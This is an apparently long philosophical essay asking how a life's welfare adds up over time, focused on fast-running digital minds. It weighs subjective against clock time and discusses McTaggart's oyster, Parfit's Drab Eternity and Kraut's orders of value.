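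On a global theory, whether more time improves a mind's life depends on whether the mind prefers the longer life as a whole, so 10,000 years of satisfied cravings need not add anything. Some minds might prefer a short life with a definite end. Global theories still set no general limit on lifetime welfare, because a mind could always prefer more time. A mind's speed affects its welfare only if the mind cares about speed.

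Heathwood is not persuaded by the drug case. He argues that, on Parfit's own account of pleasure, a dose you want while you are getting it is pleasant, so the craving looks much like a harmless taste for morning coffee. He also finds it unclear which desires are global. Someone can consider this morning's dose as a whole, so even the desire for it might count as global.

### Counting a good once or for as long as it lasts

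The timing of benefits seems simpler on objective-list theories. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, says that on these theories people benefit at the times when they have goods such as knowledge and friendship. But it isn't obvious when someone has an achievement. If a mathematician proves a theorem one afternoon, it is true ever after that she proved it. We might count the proof once, as something her life contains, or count it again for every year she has it to her credit. Similarly, we might count a friendship once or count each year of it.

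Suppose a digital mind completes ten projects and then lives for another 10,000 subjective years, while a human completes ten equally good projects and lives for another 50 years. Suppose also that each project is worth 50 units if we count it once, or 0.7 units in each year after its completion if we count it over time, so that ten projects keep a mind at level 7. A third mind is like the first but completes another project every ten years. The table leaves out the time spent on the first ten projects and any pleasure the minds take in them.

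| Life after the first ten projects | Each project counted once | Each project counted every year |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 50 years | 500 | 350 |
| Digital mind, 10,000 years | 500 | 70,000 |
| Digital mind, 10,000 years, with a new project every ten years | 50,500 | 99,920 |

The first two lives are equally good if we count each project once, but the digital mind's life is 200 times better if we count projects every year. The third life assumes the familiar ceiling of 10 units per subjective year. The fifth extra project would take the mind above that ceiling, so its welfare stays at 10 units a year from then on, and the other 995 extra projects add nothing to the last column.

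The ceiling affects the middle column differently. If no year can contain more than 10 units of welfare, a project worth 50 units can't add them all when it is completed. Someone who counts the project once could spread its value over the years of work, or say that the value belongs to the life as a whole, where a momentary ceiling doesn't apply.

If the mind enjoys its finished projects for 10,000 years, a theory that includes pleasure on its list can count that pleasure over time while counting the projects once. Some desire theorists would also count the mind's continuing wish to have completed them. Choo imagines Helen, who sang karaoke at university without caring whether she was any good. At fifty, she starts wanting to have sung well. Choo thinks that if she did, she benefits at fifty, when she has the desire. By the same reasoning, a mind that goes on wanting to have proved its theorems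 would benefit for as long as it wants this. A concurrentist would say that the mind does not benefit from this desire, because what it wants is in the past.

On perfectionism, the answer depends on whether flourishing means developing one's capacities or exercising them. A digital mind might become an excellent reasoner in fifty years, and if only that development matters, the next 10,000 years add little. But the mind can keep reasoning well, so if exercise matters, every further year can add to its lifetime welfare, unless the perfectionist averages welfare over the life instead of summing it.

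### Is there a limited stock of goods?

Counting each good only once does not by itself limit lifetime welfare, as the third life shows. If only 1,000 projects were worth completing, each worth 50 units, no life could get more than 50,000 units from them, and running faster would only use them up sooner. But if there is always another worthwhile project, and the value of each new one doesn't shrink too quickly, the total can grow without limit. Even a fixed number of goods limits the total only if each good has a maximum value, since a mind that could complete only ten projects might still make each one much more valuable than the last.

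Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, argues that there is no absolute limit on how much knowledge, friendship and similar goods a life could contain. For any finite life, a longer one seems possible, and it could keep accumulating these goods at an ordinary human rate. Alternatively, an omnipotent being could speed everything up and fit any amount of knowledge and friendship into a life of one second. The argument from long lives works easily if we count goods for as long as someone has them. If we count each good only once, the mind also needs something new to learn or someone new to befriend. Mathematics alone has infinitely many truths, but most are hardly worth knowing, and a mind might run out of worthwhile ones.

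An objective-list theorist could instead put no limit on these goods but cap how much they can add to welfare. Pummer considers such a cap because it would explain why, as many people think, a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain could not be extremely good, however much knowledge it contained. Suppose the cap is 1,000, and that 5 units of these goods contribute 300, 200 units contribute 999, 500 units contribute 999.99, and 20 million units contribute 999.999. Pummer finds it implausible that going from 5 to 200 units should matter so much and going from 500 to 20 million hardly at all. If the cap applied only to lives with enough pain, a tiny amount of extra pain could make an arbitrarily large difference to how good a life is, which he also finds hard to believe.

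He thinks this is a reason to take hedonism more seriously. But hedonism itself sets no limit on lifetime welfare. Even the capped theory sets no limit if it lists pleasure as a good but exempts pleasure from the cap, since pleasure can keep adding to the total after the other goods have levelled off.

### Fast achievements and short friendships

Speed seems less important for achievement than for pleasure. If a digital mind with a speed factor of about 3,650 spends a subjective decade on a proof, it finishes in one calendar day, but the proof is as great an achievement as if it had taken ten calendar years. This suggests that clock time doesn't matter. To test whether subjective time matters, we can consider a mind that finds a shorter route to the proof and needs only one subjective day. Someone who values effort may think that this mind achieves less. But on the account of achievement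 that Shulman and Bostrom cite, the value depends on how far the result comes from the exercise of practical reason, and a day's work could involve as much of that as a decade's. This supports counting what a mind achieves and ignoring how long the work took.

Speed matters again if the value of knowledge depends on how long a mind has it. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen notes that we can also ask whether clock time or subjective time is the right measure for goods other than pleasure. He thinks the case for felt duration is most natural for experiences, which seem good or bad because of how they feel. Knowledge doesn't obviously need to feel like anything, but if we measure it by clock time, a mind switched off and stored for a million years seems to benefit from its knowledge that whole time. To avoid this, we could count only the time when the mind is running, or when it is using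 what it knows.

Friendship is the hardest case for the view that a good counts only once, however long it lasts. Suppose two people become close friends and one of them dies a year later. Almost nobody would say that the survivor loses only the pleasure of her friend's company, but this follows if all that matters is having had a friend, since she already has that good in full. Losing the friendship after one year also seems worse for her than losing it after fifty, even if the two periods contained equal amounts of pleasure and grief.

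A defender of counting once could reply that a friendship is a single good that takes time to complete, and early death leaves it unfinished. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might be made up of loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of past interaction. Loyalty and understanding could be complete within a few years, but the history gets longer every year. The reply therefore explains why one year of friendship is worth less than fifty, but whether 10,000 years are worth more than 500 depends on whether the later history adds anything of a kind the friendship lacked before.

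The reply works less well for ordinary time together. If an evening with an old friend is good partly because the two are together again, and not because it adds something new to their friendship, the ten-thousandth such evening can be as good as the tenth. An objective-list theorist could accept this about friendship and still count each proof only once. But if even one good adds a fixed amount of welfare each year, lifetime welfare can grow without bound as life gets longer, even if repeating the other goods adds nothing.

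## Does running faster make a life longer in the sense that matters?

We can measure how long a friendship or pleasure lasts in clock time or in subjective time. The formula M × s × T uses subjective time, so it counts a thousand years for every calendar year that a digital mind runs at a speed factor (s) of 1,000. If only clock time matters, s drops out, and a fast mind gets no more welfare from a calendar year than a slow mind with the same momentary welfare.

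In 2014 Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that where the duration of an experience matters in its own right, we should measure it in subjective time. They called this the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. Their main example is an upload, a program that reproduces the workings of a scanned human brain. An upload running a thousand times faster than the original would experience about 17 subjective minutes every second. It would serve a prison sentence of four subjective years in a day and a half, while a sentence of four calendar years would feel like 4,000 years. The principle also suggests that if the upload and a human were in equally intense pain, it would be more urgent to help the upload.

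Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't argue for the principle. According to *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who notice the difference between the two kinds of time usually assume that subjective time is the one we care about.

### The same life at two speeds

The best support for the principle comes from imagining one life at several speeds. Mogensen, who rejects the principle, describes a woman called Simone, whose neural activity is all recorded from birth by tiny probes in her nervous system. After her death, engineers use the recording to run computer simulations of her whole life. Suppose the simulations are conscious, so that each run creates a new person with exactly the experiences Simone had. One run takes decades and another takes less than an hour, but the computations are the same, and a copy can't tell from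 her experience how fast she is running. Many people conclude that the copies' lives are equally good, at least as far as experience goes. Since the runs differ enormously in clock time, it seems that clock time can't be what matters.

Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) contains a shorter argument. If two experiences are exactly alike from the inside, they have the same value in themselves. Five minutes of pain at the normal rate feels exactly like ten minutes of the same pain when time seems to pass twice as fast, so the two are equally bad. Someone might object that ten minutes contain twice as many one-second pains as five, and that more pain is worse. The blogger answers that more pain is worse only if all else is equal, and here the rate at which time seems to pass differs. This answer is fair, but it gives no independent reason to think the rate matters.

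The thesis uses a case from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* to make the intuition more personal. Someone lifts a headset off you and asks for a turn. You are in an arcade, and your whole life so far, with all its relationships and pains, was a game that lasted a few minutes. It is hard to believe that those decades mattered only as much as a few minutes of any other game. In a second version, the game gives you false memories of everything before the last few minutes. You wake up in the same state of mind, but you have lived for only those few minutes.

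It is hard to say what makes these versions different without assuming that subjective time matters. A defender of clock time can agree that all the experiences in the first version took place. She denies only that the experiences took decades in the sense that matters.

### Intensity and duration

In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft argues that the value of an experience depends on how long it feels. If two people get the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, that person is worse off. We care about how intense the pain feels, and Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently. He takes the value of an experience to be its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration.

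Schukraft's main concern is animals. Judging by their nerves, their behaviour and how finely their senses divide up time, songbirds and honeybees seem to have between 2 and 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. If so, a minute of pain would be worse for a songbird than for us, other things being equal. Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences between species at about 70%, where a relevant difference means that some animals live at least twice as fast as others for at least half of their waking lives. He estimated that the fastest animals live no more than 100 times as fast as the slowest, with humans near the middle of the range. The speeds people discuss for digital minds are far outside that range.

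Mogensen answers the argument from intensity in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper for the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose you touch a hot stove. We care about the intensity of the burning sensation rather than the heat of the stove. Similarly, we care about how long the burning lasts rather than how long your hand was on the stove, but we can still time the burning with an ordinary clock. The analogy would support subjective time only if we cared about how intense a sensation *seems* rather than how intense it is, and Mogensen isn't sure that this distinction makes sense.

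This seems right as a reply to the analogy. But it doesn't help with Simone's case, because her copies' sensations differ only in how much clock time they take, and whether that difference matters is the point in dispute.

### Felt duration and judged duration

Mogensen agrees that it is natural to measure experiences by how long they feel, because we think welfare should be assessed from the person's own point of view. But he worries that we have only a faint idea of what it is for an experience to feel long.

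Suppose someone is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and after that it lasts five. Her mistake does not make her better off. So if subjective duration matters, it must be felt duration, which is part of the experience itself, rather than judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed.

Few psychologists have studied felt duration separately from judged duration. In the studies Mogensen cites, which used sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports of how quickly time passed were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted. That suggests that feeling and judgement are different, but the reports aren't very reliable. Someone who says the evening flew by may only have looked at the clock and found it was later than she thought.

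To a driver in a crash, time seems slow compared with how it usually seems. A digital mind that had always run a thousand times faster than a brain would have no such contrast, so time would seem neither slow nor fast to it. To solve this problem, Mogensen proposes finding out what changes in humans when time seems to slow down, then asking whether the same thing is normally higher or lower in other minds.

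The answer would also matter for ordinary human lives. Time tends to drag when we are in pain and pass quickly when we are happy. If felt duration is the right measure, an hour of pain may therefore count for more than an hour of equally intense pleasure, as some philosophers already believe on other grounds. Vacchablogga takes this as support for pessimism.

### The speed of thought

According to the cognitivist theory of felt duration, which Mogensen takes from Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, we experience outside events alongside our own thoughts and are aware of their relative speeds, so the world seems slow when our thoughts speed up. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Most people in one study of such emergencies reported thinking faster than usual, which would have helped them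 save themselves. In another study, volunteers in a frightening free fall showed no sign of seeing in finer temporal detail. This fits the cognitivist theory, which requires only that thought speeds up.

Mogensen finds the theory plausible but thinks that, if it is true, felt duration doesn't matter in itself. If two people have equally intense pains for ten seconds, and one of them has more thoughts and memories in that time, the pain feels longer to her. Mogensen can't see why it should be worse just because her thoughts move faster relative to the world. The feeling of slow time turns out to be something we wouldn't have cared about if it had been described that way. He allows that fast thinking could make her pain worse if, for example, she used the time to dwell on it or to expect more, but then it would be worse because it was more intense.

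He also doubts that we can measure amounts of thought across very different minds. Comparing how much a human and a digital mind have thought might be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The problem is smaller for an upload, because it performs the same steps as the brain it copies.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* accepts cognitivism but not Mogensen's conclusion. When we imagine thinking faster, we probably imagine our minds racing, and a racing mind doesn't seem to make a toothache much worse. But if all of someone's mental processes sped up, including all those involved in perception, she would see the world around her in slow motion rather than notice her thoughts racing. The thesis suggests that in that case the subject herself has sped up.

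This leads to a different way of adding up welfare. On what the thesis calls the container view, we look for good and bad feelings in the world, and people matter as the places where those feelings occur. It is then natural to add up feelings over clock time. On the subject view, feelings matter because of what they are like for someone, so we should ask how much of a subject each feeling happens to. If E(t) is how good someone's experience is at clock time t, and T′(t) is the rate at which the subject unfolds at that time, the two views give these totals:

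- container view: ∫ E(t) dt
- subject view: ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

A digital mind that stays at level 7 for one calendar year at a speed factor of 1,000 gets 7 units on the container view and 7,000 on the subject view.

According to the thesis, Mogensen's main worry about this proposal was that we may not be our thoughts and, if we had to choose, might identify with our feelings instead. A being that thinks but has no feelings seems hollow, and a being could suffer while having hardly any thoughts. If the subject is a stream of feelings, the speed of thought doesn't measure how much subject there is. The thesis grants most of this.

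The thesis answers that we don't measure anything else in the mind by clock time. If a brain runs at double speed, it processes the same number of hormone molecules in half the time, and nobody would say that it processed half as much hormone. We would get that result only if we took snapshots at regular intervals and added up the hormone in each one, so that a molecule counted more the longer the brain took to process it. Measuring experience by clock time works the same way. This shows that clock time is not the only natural measure. But we can count hormone molecules, and nobody has found a comparable unit of pain. The thesis says that its case is incomplete.

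### Frames of experience

Other evidence about felt duration comes from how finely animals perceive events in time. A flickering light looks steady to humans once it reaches around 60 flashes per second. Mogensen cites 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. The leatherback turtle's figure is 15. If these figures reflected how many moments of experience an animal has per second, a minute would contain almost ten times as many for the flycatcher as for the turtle. Cognitivism doesn't explain such differences, because it concerns how fast animals think, and flicker tests measure how finely they perceive.

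Another theory that might explain them is that experience comes in separate frames, like those of a film. Mogensen describes an experiment by Herzog and colleagues that provides some evidence for this. Viewers watched a stream of vertical lines in which some were slightly offset to one side. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When there were three, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled out, although the last two were just 160 milliseconds apart. The brain therefore seems to collect information for a fixed period, produce a result and start again. If it were always combining whatever it had seen in the last 450 milliseconds, the third offset should have affected the result.

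Carla Merino-Rajme bases a theory of felt duration on frames like these. Each frame feels like a single unit of time, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. She thinks we keep a rough count of the frames. Mogensen thinks we need not accept this, because someone whose frames sped up might notice only that she could see more detail, such as the small turns a fly makes in the air.

A defender might argue that a pain is worse when it takes up more frames because each frame of pain is a basic unit of suffering. Mogensen replies that a mind could have continuous experience, with no frames. We might then have to treat an unbroken stretch of its experience as a single frame, in which case eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. If we said instead that the stretch contained infinitely many frames, or that there was no fact about how many, we couldn't sensibly compare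 its pain with ours.

He finds two candidates for a better explanation. The first assumes that intense pain is disproportionately bad. Suppose the badness of a moment of pain is the square of its intensity, and a pain has intensity 2 for one moment and 8 for the next. A mind with fine temporal perception feels both levels, for a total badness of 4 + 64 = 68. A mind that blurs them together might feel 5 both times, for a total of 50. So finer temporal perception could make a fluctuating pain worse, but it would make no difference to a steady one, and nobody knows whether blurred pains average out in this way.

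The other explanation is that we may be unconscious between frames without noticing. If the frames of pain each last as long as before but come closer together, pain fills more of each second, and that is surely worse. Suppose each frame lasts x milliseconds and the gap after it lasts y, so that pain fills x out of every x + y milliseconds. At most, it could fill all of them, which would make the pain worse by a factor of

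(x + y) ÷ x = 1 + y/x

Nobody knows how long the pain in each frame lasts (x) or how long the gap between frames is (y). If x were 40 milliseconds and y were 10, there would be 20 frames per second, and pain would fill 80% of the time. Closing the gaps would raise the rate to 25 frames per second and make the pain 1.25 times as bad. After that, more frames could fit into a second only if each one got shorter, which wouldn't increase the time spent in pain because pain would already fill the whole second.

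If the same holds for pleasure, and a human at the ceiling gets 10 units of welfare in a calendar year, a digital mind with equally intense pleasure could get at most 12.5, however fast it ran. Closing the gaps could multiply our welfare by 1,000 only if we are now conscious for a thousandth of the time. With frames of 40 milliseconds, that would be one frame every 40 seconds. For a factor of a million, it would be one frame every 11 hours.

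Mogensen stresses that this explanation is speculative. The experiments suggest that the content of experience changes in jumps, but consciousness could hold each frame until the next replaces it, as a screen can. Even if there are gaps, each frame might get shorter as the frames come faster, in which case pain would fill no more time than before. On this explanation, a pain with fewer gaps is worse because it fills more clock time, not because it feels longer.

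Michael St. Jules pointed out in a comment on Mogensen's summary that the argument assumes each frame takes some time. If frames were instantaneous, with gaps between them, it would be natural to count them, and twice as many frames would mean twice as much pain. In the formula, y/x has no limit as x shrinks towards zero. An instantaneous pain would have a clock duration of zero but would still be a pain. Mogensen replied that he would have to think more about this interesting point, but his first thought was that quantities of this kind cause trouble elsewhere too, since an event can have a probability of zero and still be possible.

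The thesis raises the more basic objection that frame rate alone can't make time feel slow. If someone's frames came twice as fast but her mind took in a conversation at the usual speed, she would experience it in finer detail. If her subjective time ran ahead of the conversation, she would have to experience parts of it before they happened. So a higher frame rate can slow someone's experience of the world only if her thinking also speeds up, which is the cognitivist explanation.

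### Is it enough that the copies can't tell?

Mogensen's discussion of the theories doesn't explain the case of Simone's copies. Even if we can't say what felt duration is, it may seem obvious that the copy who runs for an hour and the copy who runs for decades have equally good experiences. He considers two arguments for this claim.

One argument is that the copies' experiences are indistinguishable to them. Whether that is true depends on which moments we compare. Ten minutes after each run starts, their experiences are very different, because the fast copy may be middle-aged by then. Their experiences match at the same subjective age, but comparing them that way already assumes that subjective time is the right way to line them up. Mogensen thinks each choice begs the question.

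We could avoid choosing by calling two experiences indistinguishable if their moments can be paired in *some* way so that the subject couldn't tell the two moments in any pair apart. But then indistinguishable experiences can differ in value. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that exists for one second and feels a constant pain throughout. Another mind feels exactly the same pain for two seconds. We can pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, and no subject could tell the paired moments apart. But the longer pain seems worse, because it is just like the shorter one at every moment and lasts twice as long.

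A reader of the summary compared this with saying that the numbers from 0 to 1 are the same as the numbers from 0 to 2 because we can pair them up. That is clearly a mistake, and Mogensen's definition may be attractive only because of the same mistake. Mogensen replied that his definition also requires that the subject be unable to tell the paired moments apart.

The case does show that two pains can be alike from the inside without being equally bad. But it doesn't settle whether the longer pain is worse because it takes more clock time or because more goes on in the mind. Suppose both minds are programs. If the one with the longer pain goes through twice as many steps as the other, almost everyone will agree that its pain is worse. If it goes through the same steps at half the speed, Bostrom and Shulman's proposal about computation implies that the two pains are equally bad. Mogensen's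 description fits both possibilities, so a defender of subjective time can accept that the longer pain is worse when it involves more steps, but deny that it is worse when the same steps just run more slowly.

Mogensen also considers an argument based on the computation itself rather than on what the subject can tell. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, describes a computation as a sequence of steps without specifying how long each takes. If minds are computations in this sense, how long they take to run should make no difference to them or to their welfare. Mogensen replies that this treats a well-known weakness of the model as a discovery about minds. Critics of computational theories often complain that real thinking takes time and that the model leaves this out. Defenders usually answer that facts about timing can be added to the model. Neither side thinks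 that timing is irrelevant because the model omits it, and we shouldn't assume that it is irrelevant to conscious experience either.

I think... 

Suppose an engineer pauses the simulation for a year while one of Simone's copies is partway through a sentence. The copy will finish the sentence without noticing the pause, and it seems clear that the pause does her neither good nor harm. Another comment on Mogensen's summary applies this to clock speed. When engineers lower a chip's clock speed, signals cross its circuits as fast as before, but the chip waits longer between steps. The commenter argues that these waits matter no more than a period of unconsciousness.

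A defender of clock time could accept this. If the copies are conscious only while signals are moving, runs that differ only in the length of the waits contain the same amount of conscious clock time, so the copies are equally well off. But engineers could also slow a run by using circuits in which signals move more slowly, and that would still lengthen each pain. It would be strange if doubling a run's length with slower signals made every headache in it twice as bad, but doubling it with longer waits made no difference.

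She could instead say that experience continues through the waits, as a picture stays on a screen. On that view, both ways of slowing the run make the headaches worse. But if a millisecond's wait in the middle of a headache adds a millisecond of pain, it is hard to see why a year-long pause wouldn't add a year of pain.

### Other measures of felt duration

Mogensen leaves open the possibility that some theory could make felt duration matter, and he challenges anyone who thinks so to produce one. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) may offer a candidate. It builds on earlier work that explains felt duration by how much noticeable change a person perceives, and proposes that felt duration corresponds to "information length", roughly the total distance that a mind's beliefs travel as they change. One prediction is that time should feel longer when people are more confident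 in their beliefs.

This measure suits Simone's copies. The length of a path doesn't depend on how fast someone walks it, so every copy's life would have the same felt duration. But it doesn't work as a measure of the amount of pain. If nothing in someone's mind changed during eight hours of agony, including the pain, her beliefs would travel no distance and the measure would be zero.

Research on language models has not settled the matter either. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that the models' judgements of distance in time follow the Weber–Fechner law, a pattern from human psychology in which equal ratios seem like equal steps. This concerns how the models represent time, and a historian can judge how far apart two battles were without feeling the years between them. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) examines whether the models have any sense of time passing, and notes that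 the number of tokens, the pieces of words they read and write, roughly corresponds to how long a human conversation takes. Counting tokens would give a measure like subjective time, since a reply contains the same number on fast hardware as on slow, but it would measure felt duration only if the models felt anything.

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the language model Claude plays a conscious AI and describes its time as a series of "discrete forevers", unlike the flowing time of humans. The paper warns that we need not take such statements as authentic reports of an inner life. They could as easily come from the many human texts that contrast flowing time with separate moments.

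### What the clock-time view costs

If clock time is the right measure, we can make a happy simulated life better by running it more slowly. The table shows the same life of 80 subjective years, at a constant welfare level of 7, on three computers. We assume that experience fills the whole run.

| Speed factor | Time the run takes | Total in subjective time | Total in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
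| 1,000 | 29 days | 560 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 80 years | 560 | 560 |
| 1/1,000 | 80,000 years | 560 | 560,000 |

The copy in the last row has the same experiences as the copy in the first row, but on the clock-time view her life is a million times as good. If the rest of your life ran at half speed, you would have no more conversations or summers than before, and you would never notice the difference. It is hard to see why you should want this for your own sake. Pausing a simulated person for a year seems to do her no good, so it would be strange if spreading the same steps over 80,000 years did her a great deal of good.

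The clock-time view has worse implications for suffering. An hour of agony in a simulation would become a thousandth as bad if the computer ran it in 3.6 seconds. Faster hardware could therefore make a miserable life almost harmless, even though the victim would still go through every moment of it. The thesis gives an extreme version, a choice between one second of agony and half a second of the same agony that feels like a million years. Its author could not bear to choose the half second, whatever theory might recommend it.

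A defender of clock time can reply that the two-second pain is worse than the one-second pain even though the mind can't notice the difference. If people can suffer more without being able to tell, they can also be happy for longer without knowing it. But this reply depends on the judgement that the two-second pain is worse, which is most convincing when we imagine that the second mind does twice as much.

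The clock-time view removes the advantage of running a mind faster, but it also gives people who want to create as much digital welfare as possible a reason to build many minds and run them slowly. If the computing power a mind needs rises in proportion to its speed, the hardware that runs one mind at a speed factor of 1,000 could instead run 1,000 minds at human speed. Total welfare would be the same either way in subjective time, but in clock time the slower minds would together have 1,000 times as much each year. At a thousandth of human speed, the same hardware could run a million minds, with a million times the fast mind's welfare in clock time. This could continue until storing all the minds became impractical.

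Someone might be unsure whether subjective time or clock time is the right measure. Schukraft gives a 70% probability to morally relevant differences in animals' rates of experience. Mogensen finds 10–30% more plausible, though he describes his figures as unstable. He accepts that the rates may vary as much as Schukraft thinks, but doubts that the variation matters. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to subjective time and an 80% chance to clock time, and considers a digital mind with a speed factor of 1,000 that is always as happy as a certain human. If she takes the human's welfare in a year as her unit, the digital mind's expected welfare is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 200 units. If she takes the digital mind's welfare in a year as her unit, the human's expected welfare is 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.8, so the digital mind has only 1.25 times as much. To work out how much extra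 weight to give fast minds, we therefore need to know which unit stays the same across the two views, as well as how likely each view is.

If clock time is the right measure, the most welfare a life can contain is M × T. A mind at level 7 that runs for 80 calendar years gets 560 units, like the human, whatever its speed. But Mogensen's argument does not limit T, so a digital mind that never ran faster than a human brain could exceed any given total by lasting long enough.

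## Can enough time at a low level beat a short excellent life?

On the additive view, it can. A century at level 10, the ceiling in the examples so far, comes to 100 × 10 = 1,000 units. A life at level 0.01, barely better than nothing, reaches the same total after 100,000 years and exceeds it with any further time. A digital mind with a speed factor of 1,000 would live those 100,000 subjective years in one calendar century. If subjective time is the right measure, a digital mind whose life is barely pleasant could then have a better life than someone who spent a hundred years at the ceiling. Many philosophers take results like this as a reason to reject the additive view.

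### The oyster, Haydn and the Drab Eternity

The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted such a result in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compared a human life with an "oyster-like" one, which has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. Richard Kraut's *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017) describes the human in this comparison as living for a million years with abundant knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. McTaggart held that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough, and a million times better with enough further time. On our scale, a million years at level 10 come to 10 million units. An oyster at level 0.01 would need a billion years to match that total, and a million billion years to have a million times as much.

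McTaggart expected some moralists to find this repugnant. He thought their repugnance depended on believing that quality matters immensely more than quantity, which seemed to him neither self-evident nor provable. Without that belief, it is hard to deny that the oyster's total would eventually overtake the human's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists McTaggart's passage among the forerunners of Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", the claim that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. McTaggart's oyster raises the same problem about the length of a single life rather than the size of a population.

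In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines an angel offering a soul waiting to be born a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as the soul likes. If the ceiling is 10 and Haydn spends every year at it, an oyster at level 0.01 would still exceed his lifetime welfare after 77,000 years.

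In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit imagined that he could either live for another hundred years at an extremely high quality, the Century of Ecstasy, or live for ever with a life that is always barely worth living, the Drab Eternity. Nothing in the Drab Eternity is bad, but its only good things are potatoes and muzak, a bland background music. Parfit thought that each drab day would have some value for him, but no number of them would be as good for him as the century.

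The levelled-off sum doesn't support Parfit's view, because it ranks lives in the same order as the plain sum. The 0.99 discount does support it, since it makes the Century of Ecstasy worth about 634 units and an eternity at level 0.01 worth only 1. But the discount would also make ecstasy in the distant future nearly worthless.

### Superior goods

Parfit's judgement suggests a different reply, that some goods are superior to others. One good is superior to another if enough of it is better than any amount of the other. James Griffin suggests in *Well-Being* (1986), for example, that fifty years with satisfying relationships, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, great beauty and a chance to accomplish something are better than any number of years with none of these and just enough simple pleasure to make life worth carrying on.

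Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz call this weak superiority. Strong superiority, which is much harder to believe, means that any amount of the better good, however small, beats any amount of the lesser one. A minute of Haydn's life may well be worth less than a thousand years in the warm bath, even if his whole life is worth more than any number of years there.

If we measure lifetime welfare with a single number, weak superiority means that the total value of the lower good must be limited. If a century of ecstasy is worth 1,000 units, a life of muzak and potatoes must be worth less than 1,000, however long it lasts. We could instead keep separate totals for higher and lower goods, and use the lower total only to break ties.

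Keeping separate totals causes trouble with risk. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post that argues for choosing the oyster's life, quotes the economist David Friedman, who says he would accept a very slightly higher chance of a heart attack for a chocolate sundae. If sundaes only break ties, and we judge gambles by their expected totals, then no number of sundaes could justify even the smallest risk to the higher goods, which seems far too strict. If sundaes instead have a limited value on the same scale as everything else, they can be worth a small enough risk.

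Griffin's claim is about kinds of good, but a hedonist can make a similar claim about the intensity of pleasure. Stuart Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, rejects the traditional distinction between higher and lower pleasures. He still thinks that when two pleasures differ enough in intensity, no amount of the milder one can make up for losing a long period of the stronger. The two views can apply differently to the same digital mind. A mind that has close friends and understands physics, but feels everything very faintly, might have the goods on Griffin's list and yet never feel a pleasure intense enough to be superior on Rachels's view.

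### What Kraut concludes about McTaggart

Kraut's lecture brings the case closer to ordinary life by comparing an excellent human life of 85 or 90 years with an oyster that feels mild pleasure for thousands of years. He considers four ways to resist McTaggart:

- **No concern for the future**: the oyster may want to eat now, but it has no idea of itself as something that will exist tomorrow. It has one good now and another later, but never *more* good over time.
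- **A limit on pleasure**: after a few days, months or years, the oyster's pleasures stop being good for it, though it still feels them.
- **Diminishing value**: each day of pleasure adds less than the last, so that the total approaches a limit.
- **Orders of value**: human goods belong to a higher order, and enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

Kraut favours the claim about orders of value. He compares it to marking students, where someone who writes a great many C papers is still a worse student than someone who writes fewer A papers. He answers a critic who asks why more pleasure can't eventually make up the difference by saying that no explanation is needed. He knows from experience what a mildly pleasant taste is like, and he judges that a life containing nothing else, however long, would be worse than a rich human life.

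This answer will not persuade anyone who lacks the intuition. Kraut has compared a mild taste with the best human experiences, but nobody has compared a human life with thousands of years of that taste. Kraut's and McTaggart's judgements about the long life therefore both go beyond their experience.

In *The Quality of Life* (2018), Kraut defends this view more fully. His chapter *Well-Being and Time* argues that the goods that make up well-being do not lose value over time. This rules out replies that appeal to a limit on pleasure or to diminishing value. Kraut therefore agrees with McTaggart that the oyster's later years are worth as much as its earlier ones, but he denies that they could ever add up to something better than a good human life.

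Jeff McMahan's review of Kraut's *The Quality of Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers someone who becomes severely demented but stays contented. Kraut says this person's lifetime well-being "continues to increase" as long as he has oyster-like pleasures. But on Kraut's view, the increase and the person's earlier well-being don't add up to a single total, and he thinks there is good reason to hope to die rather than end up in that state.

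McMahan doubts that the gap between the orders is as wide as Kraut says. Basking in the sun with an empty mind is an oyster-like pleasure, but we sometimes prefer it to listening to Schubert. He allows that the music may still be superior, in the sense that no amount of basking is better than enough of the best music. He also imagines an unreflective castaway who spends his days sunbathing, swimming and eating coconuts. The castaway's well-being is low, but his life seems worth living. If dementia is worse than this, McMahan thinks it is because of what the person has become, not because simple pleasures are no longer good for him.

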